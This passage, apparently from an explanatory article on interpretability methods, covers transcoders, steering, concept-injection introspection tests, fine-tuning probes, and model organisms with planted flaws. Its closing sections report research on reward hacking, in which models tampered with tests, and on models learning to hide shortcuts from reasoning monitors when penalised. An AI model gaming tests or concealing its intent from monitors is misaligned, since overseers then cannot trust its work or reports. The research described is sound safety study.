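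The researchers trained the transcoders in three ways, all to match the model's final predictions. During the test, they also varied whether each transcoder read the original residual stream or one that contained the errors of the earlier transcoders.

| Training | Test | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | One layer replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One layer at a time | All four replaced | 0.56–0.99 |
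| All four, original inputs | Same as training | 0.18 at best |
| All four, original inputs | All four, errors passed on | 2.9–3.5 |
| All four, errors passed on | Same as training | 0.32 at best |
| All four, errors passed on | All four, original inputs | 1.6–2.2 |

A rise in loss of 0.13–0.19 reduces the typical probability of the correct token by 12–17%. A rise of 2.9–3.5 divides it by 18–33, which leaves the model nearly useless.

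The last two rows are more troubling for explaining the original model. Transcoders trained on inputs that included earlier transcoders' errors predicted fairly well, but did much worse when given the correct inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original MLPs don't make. A low loss therefore doesn't show that a substitute works like the part it replaced.

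Bushnaq and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which divides up the model's own weights, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in transcoders. Their method raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 in all three kinds of test. The best transcoders raised it by less when tested the way they were trained.

Researchers also report how often the altered model's most probable token matches the original's. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. With their largest transcoder, the top token matched on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the memory tasks under study. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so researchers can't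 use either figure to predict agreement on a new task.

Another common measure can make a substitute look better than it is. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives its formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here L<sub>zero</sub> is the loss when the researcher replaces the activation with zeros, which usually ruins the model's predictions. If the losses were 10.0 with zeros, 3.0 with the substitute and 2.7 for the original, the score would be 96%. But the substitute would still raise the loss by 0.3, almost as much as in the best test above with errors passed on. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an older result in which substituting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features at one layer of GPT-4 made its predictions only as good as those of a model that had completed 10% of its training.

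Reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict these losses either. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested a simpler substitute that kept only some of each MLP's own neurons and added a trained linear correction. It reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's token probabilities closer to the original's. Some of what the transcoders reproduced evidently had little influence on the predictions.

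### Adding the error back

Researchers can remove the damage by adding the reconstruction error back. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model. For a given prompt, the researcher runs the original model, records the error at each layer, and adds it to the transcoder's output. Apart from rounding, every later layer then receives the same input as in the original model.

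This match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. A transcoder that always outputs zero would have an error equal to the MLP's entire output, and adding that error back would also restore the model's answer perfectly.

The explanation has to account for the error separately. The open-source tool circuit-tracer draws graphs of how the features in a model affect one another and the final answer. These graphs include "error nodes" alongside the features and input tokens. In the earlier invented example, the first transcoder supplied 0.27 of the 0.30, so the error node would supply the remaining 0.03. A researcher can see how much influence the error node had but not what it represents.

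The recorded error is also valid only for one prompt. If the researcher changed the prompt or edited a feature, the real MLP would produce a different output, and the old error might no longer equal the difference between that output and the stand-in's. The method also freezes the attention patterns, which makes the links between features linear and easier to trace. Because the patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

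### Describing a copied activation in words

A natural-language autoencoder is also trained to rebuild an activation, but it leaves the original in place. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built this tool at Anthropic from two language models that started as copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One writes a short description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

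The tools in the paper explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations. If the researchers put the reconstructed activations into Claude, the missing 20–40% could change its answers considerably. When they only want a description, they leave the original activations in place, so even a poor description doesn't affect Claude's answer. As with an activation probe, only the code that copies the activations could disturb the model.

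Misreading is a bigger risk, because the descriptions often include false details, such as naming a particular historical source when the text is only about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur across neighbouring tokens.

They therefore used the tool to form hypotheses and checked them by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples with the question translated into English but the answer still in the original language.

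Researchers can also use the same tool to deliberately change what Claude does. They can edit the description, convert it back into an activation and use the difference to steer the model.

### Checking a finding on the deployed model

A finding from a stand-in component is a hypothesis about the original, because the two can produce the same outputs in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, demonstrates this in a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. A cross-layer transcoder gave the right answers but replaced a calculation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps, so it explained the model's calculation wrongly. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour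 in real language models. A researcher can test such explanations by making the change that should matter under each one, with the original MLPs running, and checking which explanation predicts the result.

A researcher can check a copy that has the same weights by running it and the deployed engine on identical text, then comparing both the output probabilities and the activations that the finding concerns. Comparing only the final output would miss the changes that folding and centring make to the activations.

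The deployed model may not have the same weights as the research copy, however, because many operators quantise the weights, storing them with fewer bits to save memory. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether features found at full precision survive quantisation. Duan ran the original and quantised versions of Gemma-2-2B on the same 500,000 tokens and computed the features of both with the same sparse autoencoder. A feature counted as surviving if its values in the two versions correlated above 0.9. The perplexity in the paper's title is the exponential of the next-token loss, so lower is better.

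| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, nearly a fifth of the features had degraded, but the model predicted text slightly better than the original, so an operator who checked only perplexity would have seen no problem. Duan rounded the weights in the simplest way, and more careful methods might preserve more features. On the other hand, correlation ignores scale. If every value of a feature halved, the correlation would still be 1, but an alarm with a fixed threshold might stop working.

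Features with low peak activation were the least likely to survive quantisation. At 6 bits, 5% of those in the lowest quarter survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Quantisation seems to affect activation probes less. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) cites another study by Duan in which quantisation typically lowered the probes' AUROC by less than 0.01, and further training of the model posed a greater risk to them.

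*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* also proposes a control for researchers who compare directions in activation space, such as the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. Two estimates of the same direction will differ if each comes from a limited number of examples. The control is to split the examples in half, estimate the direction from each half within the quantised model, and compare the two estimates. If they agree no better than the estimates from the original and quantised models do, the apparent change in direction between the models may only be sampling noise.

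## Writing to activations, and whether the model notices

An engineer with a debugger can overwrite a register to test whether a wrong value there explains a fault. Researchers similarly change an activation in a language model and check whether its answer changes. They intend these edits to change behaviour, whereas any change caused by passive reading is unwanted. The risk is that an edit creates behaviour the model would never show by itself. The model may also be able to detect an edit, and since 2025 several groups have tested whether models can report them.

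### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In the prompt used in the tutorial *Causal Interventions*, John and Mary have gone to a store, and the text stops just before the name of the person John gives a drink to. The next word should be "Mary", and the researcher measures how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John". Swapping the names in the prompt makes "John" the right answer and the difference negative.

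Suppose the difference is +3 for the original prompt and −3 for the swapped one. The researcher reruns the swapped prompt but overwrites one attention head's output with its value from the original run. If the difference rises to +1.5, the patch has restored 4.5 of the 6 lost points, so that head probably carries information the answer depends on.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If the model then does worse, it was relying on that component. Patching and ablation can give different results, and so can two kinds of ablation. For example, a head may look important when its output is replaced with zeros but irrelevant when its output is replaced with an average.

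Steering adds a vector to the residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the activation, v is a direction that represents something, such as the concept of bread, and α sets the strength. The same α can mean very different things in different layers. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model that accepts images, grew about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41. They therefore scaled each edit to the activation it changed:

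$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

The vector v̂ has length 1, so an α of 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation.

### How an edit can create what it was meant to reveal

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there. To study one possible cause, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took 108 photographs and chose an object missing from each. They then added that object's vector, at an α of 0.2, where the model processes the image. No caption mentioned the missing object without the vector, but 87% did with it. The experiment shows that adding an object's internal representation can make the model mention the object, but whether the model's ordinary mistakes arise in the same way remains an open question.

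Some edits are so large that the model would probably never reach the resulting state on its own. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) injected the concept "lightning" into two models at eight times the average activation length. If the added vector is at right angles to an original activation of average length, the original contributes only 1/65 of the squared length of the sum (1² + 8² = 65).

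The experimenters also wrote the start of the answer, stating that the model detects an injected thought, and left the model to fill in only the word. Both models ranked "lightning" first with the injection, and 18,967th and 25,338th without it. This shows that a model can name injected content, but not that it would have reported the injection unprompted.

A different problem with ablation is that later layers may compensate for the missing component. Suppose a head normally adds 2 points to the right answer's score, and when it is removed, other heads add 1.5 points more than before. The score falls by only 0.5, so the head looks a quarter as important as it was. In an early example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023, *Interpretability in the Wild*) removed the GPT-2 heads that normally copy the right name in the task with John and Mary. The difference between the two names' scores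 fell by only about 5%, because backup heads took over. Researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect, and *Causal Interventions* recommends removing the suspected backups along with the original component.

Strong edits can also make the answers incoherent. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards wrong answers to factual questions. At the highest strength they tried, 55% of its answers were incoherent. Incoherent answers don't count as the intended wrong answer, so measuring only how often the model gave that answer would make it look resistant to steering. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested older models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. They found that interventions often made the output less coherent and worked less well than asking for the change in the prompt.

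### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used steering to test whether Claude models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word and record the activation just before the answer begins. Subtract the average activation for other words. The result is the concept vector.
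2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and does so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. On injection trials, add the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another language model grade the answer. To count as a success, the answer must be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It must also report the injection before it mentions the concept.

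The last condition matters because a model can notice a strange word in its own output. In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting anything, began to describe its state, wrote "amphitheaters" and only then reported an injection. A person reading the text could also have inferred the injection from that word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the ordinary Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. That is a good result, but it doesn't prove the false-alarm rate is zero, since a model with a true rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 trials.

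Injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 and 4. Injecting at later layers sometimes made Claude mention the concept without recognising an injection. Lindsey found that at low strengths the model typically reported nothing, while at high strengths the concept dominated its answer. With "vegetables" injected, it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled.

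Random vectors were less effective. Claude reported them only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Telling the model about the experiment also made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the injected concept.

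### Replications in open models

Other researchers can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest with 821 concepts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six models that accept images. They showed each model a plain grey picture and asked both what it saw and whether it detected an injected thought. The table includes the most successful of the six, Gemma-3-27B, and gives the range across layers for Qwen and Llama.

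| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |

The Qwen and Llama percentages exclude incoherent answers, so they would be lower as a share of all trials. For example, if half the answers at some setting were incoherent, a detection rate of 54% would mean detection in 27% of all trials.

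The effect again depended on layer and strength. In Gemma, injections at an α of 0.1 usually went undetected, and those at 0.4 or more could disrupt the required answer format. On the 50 concepts used to choose the settings, the model never succeeded with injections at layer 21 but succeeded 38% of the time at layer 37 of 62, close to the depth that worked best in Claude. In Qwen and Llama, detection peaked earlier, at layer 30.

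Small changes in wording could also remove the effect. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked about the injection before asking about the picture, Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% to zero. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same model more robust in text-only tests, where it detected injections without false alarms under several prompts. However, a prompt that required a rigid answer format suppressed detection there too.

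Macar and colleagues also studied how detection works inside Gemma and found features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "No" by default. An injected vector activates many features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. Restoring the gates to their normal values during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the suppressed values into runs with no injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

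This is good evidence that the gates help cause the report, but it also shows that an edit can make a model report an injected thought when no concept was injected. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues produced many more false reports by adding a direction that favoured "yes". Under their standard prompt, the false alarm rate rose to 83%, and Gemma named thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness".

The gates seem to develop mainly in post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection on 42.3% of control trials, which had no injection, and about as often on trials that had one.

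### What the models may be detecting

An injected vector might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose right answer was "no", and injection did not increase the number of "yes" answers. But Lederman and Mahowald tried questions more like the original, and at one of the best settings for detection, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The question about its own injected thoughts still produced more "yes" answers than either of these, so a bias toward "yes" explains only part of the effect at that setting.

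In smaller models, a bias toward answering "yes" may explain more of the apparent detection. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama-3.1-8B either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Across layers and injection strengths, the model's preference for "yes" on one question had a correlation of 0.999 with its preference on the other. They conclude that there was no general bias, because the average preference on the arithmetic question was close to zero. But we would expect such a close correlation if injection affected both answers in the same way.

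Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that injection caused almost no shift in responses to factual questions with obvious answers, but responses to confusing questions sometimes shifted more than responses to questions about introspection. Injection may therefore mainly affect answers the model is unsure about.

Naming the right concept is weaker evidence than detecting the injection, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to mention bread whether or not it notices the injection. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect a disturbance without being able to identify the concept. Gemma did better at identifying it. With the same injection, Gemma gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected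 thoughts, but in only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic objection. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model detected. They added trials that changed only the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but also often reported an injected thought on the prompt-only trials. Even with a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. Singh and colleagues conclude only that this experiment can't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

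Detecting an edit may require only a simple mechanism. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model nine sentences and added a vector to the activations of one. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation. The model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by guessing. Its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers added the vector a few layers later. A simple linear classifier that read the model's activations reached 99.1%.

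The classifier also worked on the same network before training, when its weights were still random. It identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, well above chance. A large edit evidently leaves a trace that spreads through even an untrained network.

### Why passive reading leaves nothing to detect

A copied activation leaves no such trace. Suppose the same model runs twice on the same input, once with a hook that copies activations and once without. If every activation in the model's computation is bitwise identical, the model computes the same scores for its next token. Whatever question it answers, the probability of "yes" is therefore the same in both runs:

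$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{read}) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not read})$$

A model asked whether someone is reading its activations could only guess. Reading copies the activations into memory that the model never uses, so the copy can't affect the answer. The injection experiments compare edited activations with unedited ones, so they provide no evidence that a model can detect reading.

A hook that breaks a kernel fusion changes the activations, but the initial change is tiny compared with an injection. Rounding a number to bfloat16 changes it by at most 1/256 of its value, or 0.4%, so rounding every number in a vector changes the vector by at most 0.4% of its length. Gemma detected injections best when they were about 50 times larger than this limit, and it usually missed injections half that size. There is also no particular reason for rounding errors to point towards a concept.

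Later layers can enlarge a small error, as the noise tests on Gemma-4-12B showed, so this comparison doesn't prove that rounding is undetectable. But even if rounding changes the model's answer, the model may have no information about the cause, because a larger batch could have produced the same change without anyone reading the model's internals.

A model may also behave differently because the prompt reveals that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This effect is separate from that of reading the activations, which leaves the prompt unchanged. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Removing a hook would not reduce this ability, but making the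 test look more like ordinary use might.

### Separating the effect of an edit from its side effects

A sham run for steering sets the strength to zero, so it uses all the steering software but adds nothing to the activations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes such a run with greedy decoding. If the answers from such a run differ from the deployed model's, the difference comes from the software or the copy of the model, not from the steering vector.

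Injecting random vectors of the same length tests whether the direction of the edit matters. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also accepts images, concept vectors led to reports of an injection in 30.0% of trials and random vectors in 21.3%. Without the random control, a researcher might have attributed the whole 30% to the concepts. Gemma reported none of 150 random vectors. However, vectors of the same length can disrupt a model by different amounts, because it may be much more sensitive to edits in some directions than in others.

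Testing an intervention at several strengths is more informative than testing it at one. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. An effect that grows steadily with strength is also harder to dismiss as an accident of one setting. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues asked models whether someone had disturbed their activations. With no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. The share of "yes" answers rose as random noise increased, reaching at least 95.9% in most models at the highest level.

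The more layers and strengths researchers try, the more likely they are to find a setting that works partly by luck. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore chose Gemma's layer and strength using 50 concepts and tested them on 100 others. The success rate was 38% on the first 50 and 33% on the other 100. They also counted answers in the wrong format as failures, so an edit that damaged the model could not raise the success rate by causing difficult trials to be excluded.

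## Training a model in order to measure it, or on what was measured

When a researcher stops adding a steering vector, the model goes back to computing what it did before, because the edit never touched its weights. Debuggers mostly work the same way. They put back the instruction that a software breakpoint replaced, and the program continues as written. But some measurements of neural networks involve training, which changes the weights themselves:

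$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss that training reduces, and η for the size of each step. Every later answer depends on the new θ, so removing the instrument doesn't undo the change. The only reliable way to undo it is to restore a saved copy of the old weights.

### Fine-tuning a model to find out what it knows

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Some researchers use it to test what a model has already learned. For example, to find out whether a model that predicts the paths of planets has learned anything like gravity, they fine-tune it to output the force on a planet and see how well it does.

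Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this test can destroy the knowledge it is looking for. A world model is a network's internal representation of how some part of the world behaves. Their alternative, the Non-Invasive Physical Probe or PhyIP, leaves the weights alone:

1. Run the model on simulated trajectories and record the activations h at one layer.
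2. Fit a linear map, Wh + b, that predicts a physical quantity such as force at the next time step. The same W has to serve for every time step.
3. Test the map on simulations outside the range of the training data, for example with a star of a different mass.
4. Search for a short formula that reproduces the map's output, and compare it with the known physical law.

The map is linear so that it can't compute the force itself, since a linear map can't square a distance or divide by it. If the activations held only a planet's position and the star's mass, a larger network could learn to compute the force from them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had computed it.

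For the change in a quantity over one time step, Internò and colleagues derive a limit on the map's expected squared error:

$$\text{error} \le C_1\,\epsilon + C_2\,K^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + O(\Delta t^4)$$

The first term depends on ε, the model's own error in predicting the next state. The second grows with K, which measures how sharply the quantity curves as the state x changes. The third depends on the length of the time step. A bad reading from PhyIP can therefore mean that the model predicts badly or that the quantity curves too sharply for a linear map to fit.

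They compared the methods by repeating an earlier experiment by Vafa and colleagues, using a transformer with 109 million parameters trained on orbits. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true force, and the correlation between predicted and true force, on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyIP | No | 24.5% | 0.91 |
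| Small nonlinear network reading the activations | No | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Linear map with different weights at each time step | No | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| Linear map from the raw inputs | No | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | Yes | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | Yes | 81.5% | 0.05 |

A linear map could predict the force fairly well from the model's original activations, and much better than from the raw inputs. Yet a researcher who relied on full fine-tuning would have concluded that the model represented almost nothing about force. Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its results on the same 50 sets, so 0.91 is probably a little too high, but that could hardly explain the gap.

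The paper also lists nonlinear probes among the invasive methods, which is misleading because the nonlinear probe read frozen activations and couldn't have altered them. Its weakness is that it may have computed part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. It did about as well as PhyIP in this experiment.

Internò and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning. The weights in the deeper layers had changed by about 10%. The early layers' activations stayed near 1 on a similarity score where 1 means a match, but those in the most altered layers fell below 0.2. Among the neurons whose weights had changed most, the best correlation with speed and with orbital radius dropped by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass was unaffected. The paper calls this erasure, though a drop of 0.15 sounds more like weakening.

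The fine-tuning data probably contributed a lot to the harm. The star's mass was 1.0 in every example, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses. More varied examples might have done less harm. Fine-tuning may also be a reasonable way to learn how a model adapts to a new task, which isn't quite the same as learning what its weights already contain.

The formulas differed too. The formula from the fine-tuned model included the sine of the reciprocal of another sine, which has nothing to do with gravity. The formula from PhyIP contained the correct 1/r² term, but it was added to a leftover expression in distance and mass. In Newton's law, 1/r² is multiplied by the masses, so PhyIP recovered only part of the law.

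### When fine-tuning adds the missing knowledge

Internò and colleagues also tested models of gas in three astrophysical simulations, where the task was to read out the total internal energy. The table gives percentage errors under unfamiliar conditions.

| Method | Turbulent gas layer | Red supergiant star | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyIP | 36.9% | 18.2% | 140.4% |
| Nonlinear network reading the activations | 37.2% | 19.1% | 125.5% |
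| Fine-tuning the last layer | 32.5% | 23.4% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 41.2% | 21.1% | 18.3% |

In the first two simulations, fine-tuning made little difference, so the collapse in the orbital experiment doesn't always happen. For the gas layer, PhyIP led to the formula E ≈ 1.48P, where P is pressure and the true constant is 1.5.

The supernova models predicted the next state poorly, and PhyIP accordingly could not get a usable energy reading from their activations. After full fine-tuning, the error fell to 18.3%. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model the task, so the low error reflected what it had just learned. The result was also unreliable, because the error varied by 18.5 points between tests, about as much as its average.

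Fine-tuning thus led to an underestimate of a model's capability in one experiment and an overestimate in another, so an engineer can't correct the results by assuming that they are always too low.

PhyIP can also underestimate what a model represents when it is applied to a single early layer. In the early layers of the orbital model, the nonlinear network read the force better than the linear map did, and the linear map caught up only in deeper layers.

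### Models with a planted flaw

To test an instrument, researchers need a model with a known flaw, and they often create one by fine-tuning. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. In 1985, Gait similarly planted synchronisation errors in programs to test a debugger.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, October 2025) showed that these models can be unrealistically easy to diagnose. The study examined 33 of them, based on 7 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong instructions for baking a cake. Six had learned from harmful advice, for example on medicine or investment, and six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last had learned to express a love of cats from training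 data made up only of number sequences.

Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the flaw. At a middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\right)$$

This average revealed the subject of the training. One would expect it to reveal little if fine-tuning had changed only how a model responds to questions about cakes. When the researchers converted the difference into the tokens it most resembled, 20–80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning data. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector. The cat model then responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat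 coffee".

They then gave the results to GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. It could send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the answer identified the general subject and 4 or more required specific details.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
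|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These results are impressive for such a simple instrument, but they may be due more to the models than to the instrument. Training on a moderately specialised subject left weaker traces than narrow training did, and the broad fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left few or none. In a further test on ten models, Minder and colleagues compared each fine-tuned chatbot with the text predictor from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of both chat training and the narrow training. GPT-5's grades didn't fall significantly, so the narrow training evidently dominated the difference.

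An instrument that works on model organisms might therefore fail on a flaw that a model picked up in ordinary training. If a detector flags every model trained on bad medical advice, it may be detecting the bad advice, or only that all the training data was medical. Sarfati's first overwrite detector had a similar problem, because most of its score came from predicting which tool the agent would use. One control would be to fine-tune another model on an equally narrow set of good medical advice and check that the detector doesn't flag it.

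A paired run would not expose this problem, because the trace was in the weights before anyone attached a hook.

### Why the traces appear

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the direction of the trace with the original model's value.

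For example, with invented numbers, suppose the trace points along the first of two coordinates. If the original activation is (1, 4) and the fine-tuned one is (3, 5), the replacement gives (1, 5), which removes the trace but keeps the rest of what the model learned, here the change in the second coordinate from 4 to 5.

In all three models tested, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents, as expected if the trace was helping there. On ordinary text, it improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models, where the trace had been hurting them. Gemma's predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had a comparable effect, so that result is weak evidence about the trace.

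The explanation also suggests a remedy, mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about a false fact weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting.

Mixing in ordinary text also made the models learn the false facts less firmly. This weakening was greatest in Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace disappeared with the smallest addition of ordinary text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weakening the flaw rather than making it more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still has the flaw. They can't rule out other artefacts of narrow training that mixing doesn't remove.

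### When a measurement becomes a training signal

A researcher can delete a fine-tuned copy and return to the original model, but a company that trains a model for release can't discard the changes so easily, because the trained model is its product.

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes a model earns a high score through a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests its program is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models that reason in writing before they answer often mention the shortcut in their reasoning, so companies use other models to check the reasoning for misbehaviour.

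If the grader penalises shortcuts that it finds in the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. If the shortcut still earns a high score on the task, training may favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

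Google found the same pattern in a small training run where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes this, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

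Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. An engineer who tracked only the words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

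Google measured text in this run, not activations, so the results show what happened to the model's written reasoning and solutions but not how an activation probe would have performed.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, because models can also learn more shortcuts in ordinary training.

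Engineers can test a hook's effect by removing it and running the same input again, but to test a training signal's effect, they have to train a second model without the signal, ideally from the same starting weights. Training also involves chance, so two runs could differ even if both used the same signal. Repeating the runs several times would help, but is very expensive for a large model.

### Accidents in released models

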